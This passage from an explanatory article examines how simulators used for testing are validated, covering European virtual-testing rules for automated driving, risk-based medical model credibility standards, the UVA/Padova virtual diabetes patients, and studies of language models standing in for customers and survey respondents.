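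An assessor can also run confirmatory tests of the claims in a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an explanation of this provision that the European Commission proposed in April 2026. Under the proposal, these tests may be virtual and may go beyond the conditions the manufacturer designed the driving system for, but they should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. For example, an assessor could test how a shuttle designed for fair weather reacts to snow, but should not use a simulator that cannot represent snow.

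Much of the detail is still unsettled. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identified requirements in the UN Regulation with no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions with no matching requirements. Official guidance on interpreting the rules is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Officials and industry also want to extend virtual testing to other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that a workshop in May listed uncertainty, safety margins and levels of credibility as points still needing agreement. These largely determine how far a simulated pass can be relied on. The workshop's position was that virtual testing should remain an alternative to physical testing.

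In October, ISO (2026) published a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments in both open and closed loop. The scheme does not cover the validation of individual simulation models.

### Evidence in proportion to risk

Makers of medical devices have a more explicit way of deciding how much validation is enough, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 as the standard V&V 40. The developer states the question the model will help answer, defines the context of use and then rates the risk of relying on the model. This risk combines model influence, which is how much the decision depends on the model relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision would cause. The higher the risk, the more rigorous the evidence has to be on each of 13 factors, which range from software quality to how closely the validation tests match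 the conditions of intended use.

Morrison and colleagues (2019) illustrated the standard with a computer model of a centrifugal blood pump, which can damage red blood cells as it spins. They applied the model, with the same equations and code, to two contexts of use. In one, the pump takes over from the heart during an operation. In the other, it supports a failing heart for longer, so an underestimate of the damage would do more harm. The second use therefore needs stronger validation.

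The FDA took a similar approach in its guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance sorts credibility evidence into eight categories. It separates agreement with the calibration data from validation against independent data, a distinction that is only implicit in the European driving rules.

The European rules consider nearly the same two components of risk as V&V 40: the consequences for human safety and how much simulated results influence the driving system. But they use them only to decide whether a model needs a full credibility assessment, needs one at the assessor's discretion, or needs none. V&V 40 has a finer scale, so it is more useful for deciding whether simulation can replace a direct test. Replacing the test raises the model's influence to its maximum, because no other evidence can correct the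 model's errors. A developer who cannot meet the resulting standard can lower it by adding real tests, so that less depends on the model.

Under risk-based validation, uses where a wrong decision would do the most harm require the strongest evidence, but real data are often scarcest for those uses.

### Ordinary validation, extreme use

A manufacturer may validate its simulator in ordinary traffic and then use it for near-crashes that it does not want to stage physically. The European regulation encourages this to some extent, because physical tests must avoid significant damage to the vehicle where other means of validation are available. It also requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". The manufacturer would need to prove this for near-crashes, but Part 4 gives no method for doing so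 from ordinary driving.

Whether ordinary validation is enough for an extreme scenario depends on what makes it extreme. A child running out from behind a parked van is rare in traffic, but testers can stage it on a track with a soft dummy, and braking for the dummy from 50 km/h is physically much like any other stop from that speed. A simulator validated on a few such runs can reasonably cover hundreds of variations in the child's speed and the van's position. Validation on dry stops is not enough for black ice at 110 km/h, because the tyres behave in ways that dry stops don't reveal. Another driver who panics and swerves into the wrong lane is even harder to simulate, because the developer can neither stage the event safely nor work out the driver's reaction from physics.

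As part of its uncertainty analysis, the European regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches, where possible, to estimate the uncertainty in a model's structure. This comparison can also show a developer that they are using a model beyond the conditions their data cover. In the braking example, one simulator has no delay, one adds a fixed distance and one has a half-second delay. Their results are nearly the same at town speeds but differ by up to 21 metres at 110 km/h, which would show the developer that the town data are not enough to predict braking on the motorway.

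The developer could add a 21-metre safety margin, but a driving system might then fail simulated tests in many situations that it would handle well on a real road. Testing a few real motorway stops is still the better solution. The comparison also depends on someone having thought of the right alternatives. All three simulators could agree closely and still be wrong if they ignored how brakes weaken as they heat up.

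If a developer can't stage an extreme scenario even in part, using the simulator for it requires an argument for why the simulator's errors should stay small there. If that argument is weak, the simulator can still suggest failures to look for on the track, but a lack of failures in simulation is little evidence that the system will handle the scenario.

### Simulators for testing language models

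No regulator appears to have issued a comparable rule for the simulators that developers use to test language models. The FDA's 2023 guidance covers models built on physics or known mechanisms and excludes machine-learning models, so it would not apply to a language model simulating a patient. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance applies a similar risk-based method to AI, but only when the AI's output supports a regulatory decision about a drug.

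The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. The accompanying voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, includes simulations among acceptable evaluation methods and calls for external validity, meaning that results should hold outside the test. The code does not require developers to state a tolerance for differences between simulated and real users, or to define an envelope.

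Parts of the driving rules would transfer easily. A developer that tests a customer-service chatbot on simulated customers could state that it has validated the simulated customers only for refund requests in English, and publish how much their behaviour differed from real customers' behaviour in new conversations. Record-keeping would be harder if the simulated customers run on another company's model, because the developer cannot store the version it used and the supplier may change or withdraw the model before anyone tries to repeat the test.

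## From a population model to a particular case

An insulin pump controller that performs well on a virtual population may still be unsafe for a particular wearer. To check this in simulation, the developer has to adapt the generic model to that person, usually with very little data.

### A shared template

*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how medical researchers build virtual patients for in silico trials, which are run on a computer. Every virtual patient starts from the same template, a set of equations for the organ or process under study. Some parameters are the same for all virtual patients. Blood viscosity, for example, may be set to a population average. Other parameters, such as the stiffness of a tissue or how fast the body clears a drug, vary between patients.

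Modellers fix some parameters partly because a patient's records rarely contain enough data to estimate them all. Experts used to decide which ones to vary, but modellers now increasingly use global sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each parameter affects the output when all of them change across their plausible ranges. A modeller who fixes a parameter assumes that the patient is average in that respect or that the difference hardly affects the output. If the assumption is wrong, fitting the other parameters can hide the error, as the weak brakes hid the missing delay in the braking simulator.

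Balmus and colleagues distinguish four levels of personalisation by where the variable parameters come from.

| Level | Source of the variable parameters | Data needed from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Random draws from population distributions | None |
| Hybrid | Measurements of the person for some, random draws for the rest | Some, such as a heart scan |
| Patient-specific | A fit to one person at one time | Enough to fit every variable parameter |
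| Full digital twin | A patient-specific fit, with continual updates, that also guides treatment | A continuing supply |

Synthetic patients are the easiest to produce, and researchers can create thousands before a real trial recruits anyone. Hybrid patients are useful when one feature is easy to measure and others are not. For example, one study of an irregular heartbeat combined simulated heart cells with maps of weak electrical signals from real patients' hearts.

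Balmus and colleagues know of no published in silico trial that has used a full digital twin. Diabetes researchers have come closest. In a randomised trial with 72 participants, they used twins to retune insulin delivery at regular intervals, and participants could try out changes on their own twin. Participants' glucose control improved. But the twins were part of the treatment, and the trial tested that treatment on real people. The evidence on replacing tests with simulated patients therefore comes from the less personal levels, especially the synthetic level.

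### Weighing a person against the population

When a modeller has only a few measurements of a person, a Bayesian estimate combines them with what is known about the population. In the simplest case, a parameter follows a bell curve across the population, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The modeller has n independent measurements of one person, which average y, and each has an error with standard deviation σ. The best estimate for that person is a weighted average:

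estimate = w × y + (1 − w) × μ, where w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

The weight w on the person's own data rises with the number of measurements and falls as they get noisier. It is also higher when people differ a lot, because the population mean is then a less accurate estimate for any one person. Engineers can use the same formula to adapt a generic vehicle model to one vehicle.

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. Suppose it has a population mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and one measurement of a patient gives 16, with an error whose standard deviation is also 3. Then w is one half and the estimate is 13. Four measurements averaging 16 would raise w to 0.8 and the estimate to 14.8.

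With one measurement per person, pulling estimates towards the mean reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error across the population from 3 to about 2.1. But estimates for people near the average improve most, and estimates for unusual people can get worse.

| Patient's true ratio | Average estimate from one measurement | Average estimate from four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 13 | 11.5 | 12.4 |
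| 16 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| 19 | 14.5 | 17.2 |

For the patient with a true ratio of 10, the estimate after one measurement has a typical error of 1.5, half that of the raw measurement. For the patient with a true ratio of 19, the typical error is 4.7, so the raw measurement would have been better. The raw measurement is also better for about one person in twelve, those whose true ratio is more than 1.7 standard deviations from the mean.

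These errors can be dangerous. A patient with a true ratio of 16 needs 5 units of insulin for a meal with 80 grams of carbohydrate. An estimate of 13 leads to a dose of 6.2 units, and the population mean leads to 8. The excess can push the patient's blood glucose too low. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, point out that high glucose mostly does its harm slowly, while severe low glucose can kill within six hours. If the developer tests the controller on a simulated copy of this patient whose ratio is also pulled toward the population mean, to 13, a dose of 6.2 units will look correct and the test will miss the failure.

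The developer can reduce this risk by testing a range of copies instead of only the best estimate. After one measurement of 16, the 95% range for the ratio runs from about 8.8 to 17.2, which includes the true value. The range won't include every patient's true value. For a patient at 19, its upper end would average 18.7. The range also depends on the population distribution being right, especially in its tails, which are estimated from few people.

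*In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* (Schiavon, Visentin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of estimates staying close to the population value. It fitted a model of a long-acting insulin to data from 48 patients. Not every parameter could be estimated, so the study fixed one at its population value, forced two others to be equal and estimated the remaining five, using earlier population values as a starting point for two of them. One of those two, the rate at which insulin passes from the liver into the blood, had a starting value of 0.18 per minute. The middle half of the patients' estimates fell between 0.176 and 0.177, although the typical uncertainty of each estimate was about 50%.

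The 48 people's livers probably differed more than these estimates did. The data probably contained little information about this rate, so the method returned roughly the value it started with. The estimates for how fast the injected insulin's molecular complexes change form under the skin varied much more, with the middle half between 0.0041 and 0.0072 per minute. A model can therefore be patient-specific for some parameters and close to a population average for others, even when researchers fit all of them to the same person.

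### The UVA/Padova simulator

The best-known case of a regulator accepting virtual patients comes from type 1 diabetes, in which the body loses the ability to make insulin. An artificial pancreas supplies insulin using a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump and a control algorithm that sets the dose every few minutes. The algorithm is the system under test. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator of the patient, sensor and pump, built by researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Padova.

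The body model tracks glucose in the blood and tissues, insulin in the blood and liver, and food passing through the stomach and gut. It has 26 free parameters, and the most important describe how strongly the person responds to insulin. A sensor model reproduces the delay, calibration errors and noise of three commercial devices. A pump model represents two commercial pumps and the time insulin takes to travel from under the skin to the blood.

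To run a test, a researcher chooses the virtual subjects, the devices and a schedule of meals. The body model calculates the blood glucose, and the sensor model turns it into a late and slightly wrong reading. The control algorithm uses the reading to order a dose, the pump model delivers it and the body model responds. Kovatchev (2012) reports in *Diabetes Technology* that simulating 24 hours took less than two seconds.

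There were 300 virtual subjects (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), all of them synthetic. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) later explained in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* how the team had produced them. For the first version, the team had reliable parameter distributions only for adults without diabetes. It kept the variation between those adults and changed some of the averages, for instance by raising the amount of glucose the body produces. It then changed the averages again to model adolescents and children, so the variation among the virtual children with diabetes came from adults without diabetes.

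Kovatchev and colleagues report that the virtual population reproduced the range of insulin responses in real children and adults with diabetes. It also reproduced glucose traces from a trial in children and from experiments in which researchers moderately lowered adults' glucose. They also compared the sensor model's errors with those of 56 real sensors on 28 patients. About 67% of simulated readings and 69% of real ones were within 10 mg/dl of the true value. These checks support using the simulator for the population, but they don't show that any virtual child matches a particular real one.

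The simulator also allowed tests that nobody could run on people. In one, the pump jammed at its maximum rate and emptied its reservoir of 300 units into the subject. In a virtual subject highly sensitive to insulin, glucose fell from 110 mg/dl to 70, the usual threshold for low glucose, in 37.5 minutes. In a subject with very low sensitivity, the same fall took more than two hours, so an alarm designed for that subject could come much too late for the first.

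In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of insulin controllers. In April it allowed a trial in people based solely on simulated evidence that the controller was safe and effective. Kovatchev and colleagues caution that it would be premature to call the simulator FDA-approved, because the agency had accepted it only for certain preclinical experiments. Later papers, including the one by Huang and colleagues, often call it approved. The developers also wrote that simulation was a prerequisite for clinical trials and not a substitute for them.

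Human trials began within months in Virginia, Montpellier and Padova. Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues designed the controller entirely on the 300 virtual subjects, then compared it with the patients' ordinary pump treatment in *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (2010). With the controller, episodes of low glucose at night fell from 23 to 5, and the share of the night that patients spent in the target range rose from 64% to 78%. This is good evidence that a controller designed in simulation can work in real patients, at least overnight in a clinic.

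### What the early versions left out

In the first version, a virtual subject responded to insulin the same way at breakfast and dinner. The developers knew that real people's responses change during the day, but lacked the data to model this. Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA had accepted both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor for a single meal only, and that simulations of several meals would not be realistic. Yet the 2009 paper illustrated the simulator by comparing controllers over three days with three meals a day. Other researchers also simulated more than one meal. As late as 2022, *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients* listed constant insulin sensitivity among the limitations of the version it used.

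The simulator's handling of low glucose was a more worrying weakness, since low glucose is the main danger of giving too much insulin. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) note in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that trials of automatic controllers in patients had shown low glucose much more often than expected. The developers needed data from patients to correct the problem. Their 2013 version added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose, and made insulin act more strongly when glucose is low. The 2014 study then found that the simulator matched glucose traces from a clinical trial.

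The 2013 version also selected its virtual subjects more strictly. Random draws can produce combinations of parameters that no living person could have, so the team discarded any whose distance from the average combination was above the 95th percentile. If real patients followed the distribution exactly, this rule would exclude the most unusual one in twenty. The team also excluded adults and adolescents with a carbohydrate ratio above 30, who need very little insulin and so are easy to overdose. Both rules make the population more plausible, but a developer looking for failures would want to know whether any real patients resemble the excluded subjects.

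Up to this point the team had compared the simulator with groups of patients but had not fitted it to individuals with diabetes. *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects* (Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2016) did so using data from 47 patients who ate dinner, breakfast and lunch during 23-hour stays. It combined each person's measurements with the existing population distribution, as in the weighted average above. The paper found that insulin sensitivity changed over the day in every patient but followed no pattern common to all, so giving each virtual subject the same average daily curve would have been wrong for many people.

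*The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) presented a later version of the simulator, ten years after the FDA accepted the first. The later version included these changes and the rise in glucose that many patients have around dawn, and it reproduced the variation within a day seen in clinical data.

*In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller*, a study of a different kind of artificial pancreas, shows how testers can use the newer population. Each virtual patient has a typical insulin sensitivity at each meal, which the simulator multiplies every day by a random factor, usually between 0.6 and 1.4. In a harder test, the researchers also shifted each patient's sensitivity by up to 30% without changing the settings that the controller relied on, so those settings no longer matched the patient.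 Tests like this directly examine how a controller performs when its personalisation is wrong, although someone still has to decide how large an error to include.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, list rigid modelling of exercise and limited handling of meals rich in fat or protein as remaining gaps. Balmus and colleagues add that in silico trials generally leave out patients who skip doses or take the wrong ones. A controller can therefore pass every simulated test without being tested on a patient who goes for a run after forgetting to record lunch.

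### Newer controllers in the simulator

The choice of virtual patients can change a result considerably. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Schmitzer, Strobel and colleagues, 2021) tested AndroidAPS, a program that patients install themselves and that no regulator has approved. Over two simulated days, the 30 virtual patients spent a median of 82% of the time in the target glucose range. An earlier simulation of the same program had given 93%. The researchers attribute the gap to a different virtual population and some settings they could not match. Age mattered even more, with medians of 94% for adults and 74% for children, so the overall figure would lead a parent to expect too much.

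Developers of controllers that learn by trial and error depend more heavily on simulation, because they can't let an untrained algorithm experiment with a patient's insulin. Huang and colleagues describe earlier work that used more than 2.1 million hours of simulated data and reduced the time with low glucose by 99.8%. Their own controller adds a safety limiter that predicts the effect of each possible dose and rejects any that would take glucose below 54 mg/dl. With it, virtual adults spent 72.5% of the time in the target range, about 2.5 percentage points more than with the baseline, without an increase in severe high or low glucose.

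The 2.1 million hours amount to about 240 years, but they came from only 30 virtual patients. If a controller harms none of 30 randomly chosen patients, the upper bound from the 3/n rule is still harm to about 10% of the population they came from, however long each simulation lasts. With all 300 subjects of the original simulator, the bound would be 1%. Both bounds apply only to the virtual population. A controller that learned in the simulator may also have learned to exploit its simplifications, such as meals that always digest in the same way. Good results on the same simulator are then weaker evidence than they would be for a controller designed without it.

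Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, used the simulator to show that a forecaster with better accuracy scores can lead to worse glucose control. They trained a separate neural network for each of 10 virtual adults, using 70 days of data per adult, to forecast that adult's glucose. On new data of the same kind, the networks' typical error half an hour ahead was 11.6 mg/dl, compared with 18.5 mg/dl for a rule-based forecaster from Loop, an open-source artificial pancreas. They then used each forecaster to choose the insulin doses at meals. The virtual patients' glucose was in the target range 77% of the time with the neural networks and 86% with Loop.

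The networks failed because the virtual patients in the training data had followed the usual rule of taking more insulin for larger meals, so the networks could not separate the effect of the insulin from that of the food. Sometimes they predicted the effects in the wrong direction. When the combination of meal and dose was unlike those in the training data, their error in predicting glucose four hours ahead rose from 23 to 63 mg/dl, while Loop's stayed near 50.

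More data from a person therefore improve a personal model only if they include the conditions that the test will create. Seventy days of ordinary doses provide little information about the effect of an unusual dose, just as stops at town speeds provided little about motorway braking. In *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control*, Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues (2010) addressed a related problem in intensive care, using matched groups from a clinical trial to check whether virtual patients, and the trial results they predicted, were independent of the data used to create the patients. Developers need this kind of check whenever they fit a virtual patient to data from one treatment and use it to test another.

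### What the precedent supports

The FDA's decision shows that a regulator can reasonably let synthetic patients replace an animal trial, which is itself a surrogate for a human one. Kovatchev and colleagues argued that a large simulated population would reflect the differences between patients better than a few animals could. Balmus and colleagues describe a study of 62 drugs in which simulated human heart cells predicted the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm with 89% accuracy, against 75% for experiments on rabbit hearts. A simulator that accurate is a good replacement for the rabbit experiments, but it would still misjudge about one drug in nine.

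Clinical staff also provided a safety check beyond the simulator. The simulator strongly influenced the decision to start a human trial, but the early trials took place in clinics, where staff could notice problems it had missed before anyone took the device home. In two of these trials, staff entered every pump command by hand. Balmus and colleagues report that six control algorithms have reached clinical practice since the simulator's acceptance. This is encouraging, but the figure does not show how many other algorithms did well in simulation and then failed in patients.

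Diabetes was also unusually well suited to modelling. Researchers had studied for decades how meals raise blood glucose and insulin lowers it, and could write equations for both. Sensors can take a reading every five minutes, so a wrong prediction shows up quickly. Even so, the first version underestimated how often patients' glucose would fall too low. Developers who build simulated customers, or twins of individual survey respondents, have no comparable equations for how a person will answer, so their template may be wrong even before they adapt it to an individual.

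## Language models as stand-ins for people

To test a system on simulated customers or patients, developers can use a language model in place of equations. Because the model is trained on huge amounts of human writing, it can produce a plausible message from almost anyone. For the test to be useful, the simulated people also have to make the system fail about as often as real people would, and for similar reasons.

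### How a simulated user drives a test

A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation. At each turn it receives the conversation so far and a description of the user. The description includes a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and often a persona, such as an impatient man in his sixties. The model then writes the user's next message. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, compare three ways of building a simulated user for an online clothes shop:

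- prompting, in which the developer gives a general-purpose model written instructions, for example to keep messages short and to leave if it gets too annoyed;
- adding examples, in which a program finds the three real conversations most similar to the current one at each turn and puts them in the prompt;
- fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on real conversations, so that it learns to predict what each customer wrote next.

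Prompting is the easiest method because it needs no data from real users. Without that data, however, nothing corrects the model if its usual way of playing a customer is wrong.

τ-bench, a well-known test that uses simulated customers, has 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 at an airline. The simulated customer gets written instructions, such as to return an air purifier. The customer-service agent being tested cannot see those instructions, but it has the company's policies and tools for looking up and changing records in a database. After the conversation, a program compares the final database with the correct one. The agent passes if the two match exactly and it told the customer everything the task required. The program does not measure how pleasant the conversation was, so the simulated customer affects the score only through what it leads the agent to do. A customer who gives the wrong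 order number, or gives up halfway, can make a competent agent fail.

### Putting people in the simulator's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people for each task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent in the main comparison was always GPT-5.2.

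They scored each model on an index from 0 to 100, which is the plain average of six scores. Four of these cover behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how they express doubt and ask for clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. For each behaviour they count, such as the share of messages that are polite, the score is

100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h)

where m is the model's figure and h is the human figure. Equal figures score 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. The index also compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty, and the ratings that the two kinds of customer gave the agent afterwards.

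The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 for likeness to people. People themselves scored 92.7 rather than 100, because one group of participants behaves a little differently from another. General ability was a poor guide to likeness except among the GPT models, so a developer can't assume that a stronger model will simulate a customer more realistically.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer. In the air purifier task, the person gave details only when the agent asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full, polite sentences and finished in three. When the agent made mistakes, people complained or bluntly repeated themselves, while simulated customers tended to suggest trying something else.

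Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A developer who relied on the most lenient simulator would expect 22 failures in a hundred conversations and get 36. The agent did worse with four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people than it did with real participants. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic.

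The index also doesn't reliably show how well a model estimates the agent's success rate, which is what a developer most wants to know. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and GPT-4o scored 71.2, but the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points across difficulty levels, against 17.2 points with GPT-5.1. Groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points, so GPT-4o was nearly as good as another group of people for estimating the success rate. Its politeness would make it much less useful for finding out what makes customers angry.

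Asking the model to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human figure of 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human figure of 6%. Its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in the agent's success rate rose from 18 to 29 points.

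The human baseline also has weaknesses. Like the simulators, the participants were acting from a script, and the researchers used a language model to discard conversations in which participants played the part badly. Real customers want their refund and have no script, so they may differ from the simulators even more. The scoring program is another source of error, which even a perfect simulated customer would not fix. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as successes.

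### The direction of the error

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent, GPT-4o, on the shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If two developers test their agents with different simulated customers, a gap of up to nine points between the agents' success rates may come entirely from the customers.

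The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the tasks. They had already run each task five times with a simulated customer, and they chose three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. This made the average success rate with simulated customers 50% by design. With American participants, it was 45.2%.

The overall error is only five points because larger errors in opposite directions cancel out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The error averaged 15.1 points across the levels of simulated success.

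Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers sorted them. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. Some tasks therefore probably landed in the hardest group by chance, and would have gone better on a second run with the same simulator. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%. The simulated success rate across all the shop tasks was about 68%, so a second run would more likely have raised the 60% figure than lowered it.

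Both studies found that simulated customers were too polite and made the agent look too good on many tasks. They disagree about hard tasks. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation made the agent look worse than it was on these, while Zhou and colleagues mostly found an overestimate, though their headline figures average over tasks of every difficulty. The studies also used different agents and task sets, so either pattern may be specific to its setting. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated success rate by subtracting a fixed number.

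The error also depends on who the real users are. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who speak Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average. With Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English it succeeded 39.4% of the time, so simulation overestimated its performance for them by more than ten points. The average error at each difficulty level was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people over 55, the success rates were 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second, although the second included only 22 people in that age range. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly, but the average error was 18.9 points for young Indian participants, compared with 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English.

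Real and simulated conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures of each kind. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the real ones. Most of the real failures happened because the customer misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A team that fixes every fault its simulated customers expose may still see most of its real failures, because it hasn't learned how the agent should handle a confused person.

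Developers often use tests like τ-bench to compare agents, and a simulator could get every success rate wrong and still rank the agents correctly. Neither study can show whether a simulator ranks agents correctly, because each had people talk to only one agent.

### Reacting to a bad assistant

A new version of an agent may behave in ways that no earlier customer has met, so a simulated customer must predict reactions to behaviour missing from its data. Meshi and colleagues at Google designed ConvApparel to test this. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. About a fifth of the conversations were with a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords, digressed into trivia and searched a degraded version of the catalogue. Participants then reviewed each conversation and recorded how they had felt at every turn. Reported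 frustration was 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one, while reported satisfaction was 0.23 with the bad assistant and 0.38 with the good one.

The researchers trained a simulated shopper only on conversations with a good assistant, then had it talk to a bad one. A realistic shopper should become more frustrated with the bad assistant and reject more of its suggestions, as people did.

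In an article also titled *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that the prompted shopper stayed unnaturally polite and patient, although its instructions told it to leave if it became too annoyed. The two kinds of shopper that used real conversations, either as examples or for fine-tuning, became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions. A developer using the prompted shopper could make an assistant much worse and see little sign of it in the shopper's behaviour, which is a strong reason to collect some human conversations first.

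Even the better simulated shoppers were easy to tell from people. A classifier trained to distinguish real from simulated conversations identified nearly all the simulated ones, partly from their perfect grammar and predictable turn-taking. The difference in grammar matters little if the assistant responds the same way to good and bad grammar, but a developer would have to check that. The size of the simulated shoppers' reaction is also uncertain, because a language model that judged frustration from the transcripts exaggerated the difference between the good and bad assistants compared with participants' own reports.

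### Twins of particular people

A developer may want to know how particular customers would react. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides data for building language-model twins of 2,058 Americans. Each person answered about 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and spending, which took nearly two and a half hours over several weeks. To make a twin, the researchers put a person's answers into a model's prompt and asked the model to answer new questions as that person. These are digital twins only in the loose sense, because nobody updates them.

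The twins' answers to questions left out of the prompt were 71.7% accurate. When people answered the same questions again two weeks or more later, they matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. Toubia and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and get 88%. This ratio overstates the twins' performance, because random guessing already scores 59.2%. The twins' accuracy is a little over halfway between guessing and people's consistency with their own answers.

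Many of the twins' errors came from being too sensible or too well informed. One question was whether to accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of twins did. Another experiment tested whether an irrelevant number would sway people's guesses about how many African countries are in the United Nations. The irrelevant number had no effect on the twins, because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer.

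*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, put new questions to the same people and their twins. Its 19 studies covered 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news article to views on hiring by algorithm. It used several measures of accuracy, which can give different results. Suppose four people answer 1, 3, 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale. If all their twins answer 3, the average is right but the twins' answers show no differences between the people. If the twins answer 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is a point too high but the twins' answers rank the people correctly. Individual accuracy, which is one minus the average error as a share of the scale, is 0.83 in both cases. Only the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers shows whether the twins capture differences between people.

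| Information given to the model | Individual accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model a person's answers to two and a half hours of questions barely improved its individual accuracy over giving it only their age, income, politics and other basic facts. The answers did raise the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still weak. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any version was 0.232.

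The twins were not especially good at predicting averages either. Their average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers calculated that this is about as accurate as asking ten people, which costs little for a simple survey question.

Two of the distortions are a particular problem for anyone testing an AI product. The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, so a population of twins contains too few of the unusual users who are most likely to expose a failure. The twins were also more relaxed about technology than the people they represented, being more accepting of hiring by algorithm and finding targeted advertising less intrusive. A company that asked them about its new AI feature could expect overly favorable answers.

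### Correcting the twins' answers

Some of this error can be corrected. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that twins may get the answers wrong but still get the relationships between questions right. Suppose a company wants to know which customers will like a planned feature, and already has their ratings of older features. It asks each customer's twin to rate the old features and the new one. Using only the twins' ratings, it fits a formula that predicts the new feature's rating from the old ones, then applies that formula to the customers' real ratings. If twins who like an older feature, such as one-click ordering, also tend to like the new one, and the same is true of customers, the prediction can be useful even when the twins' own ratings are inaccurate.

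Fan and colleagues tested this on 500 people's film ratings. The average correlation between the twins' ratings and the real ones was 0.349. The correction formula used real ratings to raise the correlation to 0.516, while adding the same ratings to the twins' prompts raised it only to 0.406.

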